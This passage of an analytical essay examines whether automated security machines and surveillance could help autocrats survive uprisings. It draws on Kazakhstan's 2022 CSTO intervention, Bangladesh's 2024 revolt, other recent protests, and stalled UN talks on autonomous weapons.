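Kazakhstan's government was in more danger. Protests over fuel prices began on 2 January 2022, and three days later crowds burned public buildings in Almaty, the largest city, and seized its airport. Some members of the security forces changed sides, according to OSW's *Kazakhstan* (2022). President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called on the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance of six former Soviet states. It sent troops equal to about 3% of Kazakhstan's own forces, which number 77,000 including paramilitaries, according to the Human Security Centre. The last troops left on 19 January, according to The Astana Times' *CSTO Peacekeepers Complete Their Mission, Withdraw from Kazakhstan*.

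Analysts disagree about how much such a small force contributed. OSW thought it freed Kazakh units for other work, encouraged them and demoralised the protesters. Libman and Davidzon (2023), in *How to intervene symbolically*, call the mission a spectacle and argue that Russia and its allies intervened only because they knew Kazakhstan could cope alone. But Libman and Davidzon also think the mission showed Tokayev's rivals that Moscow backed him. That would have mattered to officers deciding whom to obey. Tokayev used the crisis to purge the security service and push aside his predecessor, Nursultan Nazarbayev.

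### A rescue by remote control

Guarding is the security work that today's robots do best, but soldiers would still be cheaper for a short mission. Suppose 2,500 soldiers each stand guard for 12 hours a day. Two soldiers cover one post around the clock, so the force covers 1,250 posts. Two $15,000 robot dogs per post would cost $37.5 million. If every ten posts shared one operator and two people to respond to alarms on each shift, the mission would still need 750 people, 500 of them on site. The robots would replace 1,750 soldiers, whose pay for two weeks would be about $2.1 million at the rate Russia now offers men to fight in Ukraine.

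The sender could recover the cost by reusing the robots, or by leaving them in place before any crisis. Machines already at an airport could respond within minutes instead of a day. The sender would also risk fewer soldiers, so it might agree to more rescues. But foreign soldiers are valuable partly because their deaths would probably bring in more of them, whereas Russia would not be committed to anything if a crowd smashed fifty robots.

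Future machines that could disperse crowds would change a rescue far more. Operators in Moscow would have no relatives in a crowd in Almaty and no career to protect under Kazakhstan's next government. The machines would need a communications link that survived an internet shutdown, and the state that sent them would probably control it. The operators would also answer to that state, which could order them to do nothing or to help a rival it preferred to the current ruler.

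Kazakhstan avoided this kind of dependence because the Russian soldiers went home. OSW had expected them to stay longer and Russian influence to grow. Instead, Tokayev refused to recognise the Ukrainian regions of Donetsk and Luhansk as independent states, and in 2023 his government began monitoring goods to keep some from reaching Russia. He might have been more careful if Russian technicians had still been running the machines that guarded his palace. A ruler could insist on using his own operators, but they could refuse orders, and he wanted machines in order to remove that danger.

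### Repression with less to film

Autocratic partners also protect each other from sanctions. Tansey and colleagues compare Haiti with Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe. Haiti's coup leaders had few autocratic partners in 1991 and faced measures authorised by the UN, while Zimbabwe's partners resisted Western calls for sanctions. Machines could reduce outside pressure further by helping police detain organisers one at a time, as they do in the Moscow metro, which would avoid a massacre that could be filmed.

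Quiet repression would bring little gain to a government that foreign powers already tolerate. The killing in Bahrain was public, yet the United States, whose Fifth Fleet has its headquarters there, declined to challenge the crackdown directly, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted afterwards. Quiet repression would help a ruler more if he depended on Western aid or trade but wasn't a valued ally. However, robots driving a crowd out of a square would attract more cameras than police do, which would make the repression harder to keep quiet.

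### Surveillance did not save Bangladesh's government

Sheikh Hasina had been Bangladesh's prime minister for 15 years when she fled by helicopter on 5 August 2024. Protests against job quotas had begun five weeks earlier, and the state killed an estimated 1,400 people in its attempt to stop them, according to *Who inherits the Gen Z uprisings?* (Dhar, 2026). Bangladesh spent nearly $190 million on at least 160 surveillance technologies between 2015 and 2025, according to a study by the non-profit Tech Global Institute, reported by Dhaka Stream. This was about a dollar per resident, so Bangladesh is not a test of surveillance on China's scale.

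Bangladeshis had also adapted to surveillance by censoring themselves on public platforms and moving to encrypted messaging, Diya writes in *Beyond the Shadows*. That made organisers harder to find, but Hasina's final problem was with her enforcers. Reuters reported that the generals decided the night before she fled that soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Better cameras would not have changed that decision, though machines that carried out her orders might have made it irrelevant. Her fall therefore shows the limits of surveillance, but it doesn't show that automated force would fail.

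Nepal's government fell faster. In September 2025 a ban on social media set off protests in Kathmandu, and police fired on the crowds. At least 77 people died, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned within two days. Oli led an elected coalition, so Nepal is weaker evidence about autocracy. In Madagascar the following month, soldiers from an elite unit joined the protesters, the president left the country, and a colonel took power.

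Most protests do not bring down the government. Réseau Bastille's *Un nouveau cycle de soulèvements populaires ?* (2026) lists six countries where revolts broke out between late August and mid-October 2025, and only the governments of Nepal and Madagascar fell. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Global Protest Tracker* counted about 107 significant anti-government protests in the year to September 2026, only about 17 of them in countries it classes as not free. The tracker can't measure how many other protests surveillance prevented.

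Automation could also tempt rulers into mistakes by making force easier to use. *Four factors explain why Gen Z toppled rulers* (Qayyum 2026) argues that leaders in Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and Nepal could each have made a small concession but tried to clear the streets instead. A ruler with automated security forces would be more likely to make the same choice. If the machines then failed, he would face a larger and angrier crowd.

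### What each first adopter would spread

China would spread machines most widely, because its factories could supply many governments at once. It would be less likely to operate them for another government during an uprising. During the Kazakh crisis, according to Libman and Davidzon, China stressed Kazakhstan's sovereignty and acted as a check on Russia. It would probably keep selling to whoever governed next, so its customers would get equipment but not protection.

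A Gulf state would help fewer governments but might do more for each. It could buy Chinese machines for a poorer partner and pay for their upkeep. The Gulf monarchies have been selective about whom they help. In 2011 Saudi Arabia sent troops to Bahrain, supported Egypt's president, did little for Tunisia's and opposed Libya's. Good Authority's *Why it's good for dictators to have dictator friends* (2016) finds that Saudi support broadly matched how close the kingdom's ties were to each government. Syria was an exception, since Saudi Arabia came to support the armed opposition despite fairly close ties to the government.

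Russia could offer war-tested drones and crews, which are better suited to fighting rebels or mutinous troops than to controlling protests. While the troops were still in Kazakhstan, Putin said the alliance would not allow "colour revolutions" (popular uprisings like those in Georgia and Ukraine), according to a headline in The Moscow Times' *Russia-Led Troops to Begin Leaving Kazakhstan in 2 Days* (2022). But how much Russia can help depends on its other wars. Its air force had helped keep Bashar al-Assad in power in Syria since 2015, yet in December 2024, while Russia was tied down in Ukraine, rebels took Damascus in under two weeks. The invasion of Ukraine also created mistrust among Russia's allies, which Davidzon expects to prevent another mission like the Kazakh one in the near future.

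A democracy could spread automation without meaning to. Bangladesh spent at least $40 million on surveillance tools of Israeli origin, although the two countries have no diplomatic relations. Dhaka Stream reports that Bangladesh made many of its surveillance purchases through intermediaries in other countries. An elected leader could also inherit a democracy's machines and then dismantle democracy. Export controls would not apply in that case because nothing would cross a border.

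Bangladesh shows that equipment can outlast the government that bought it. EUAA's *COI Query Response Q21 Bangladesh Surveillance of Protesters* (2025) reports that the interim government that followed Hasina dismissed and arrested the head of the national monitoring centre. But the state's eavesdropping capacity remained intact, according to Channel i Online, which cites the same Tech Global Institute study. A new government would also fear its enemies, so it would find an inherited robot force harder to leave unused than an inherited wiretap.

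### Treaties written for war

Several things could slow the spread of these systems. Uganda's broken cameras may discourage other buyers, export controls and sanctions make chips scarcer or more expensive, and rulers who value their independence, as Tokayev does, will avoid relying on a single supplier.

International law offers less protection. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states meeting in Geneva failed on 21 November 2026 to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one, but the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The conference instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide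 later whether it will be binding.

Even a binding agreement might not cover the police. The convention applies to armed conflict, including civil war, but not to riots and other internal disturbances. States could agree to give a new protocol a wider scope, but the dispute in Geneva was about the laws of war. There is a precedent for treating the police more leniently, since the Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it against rioters. The talks also concern only autonomous weapons, so a ban would not cover remote-controlled machines, including every gun and drone that Israel has been documented using against Palestinians.
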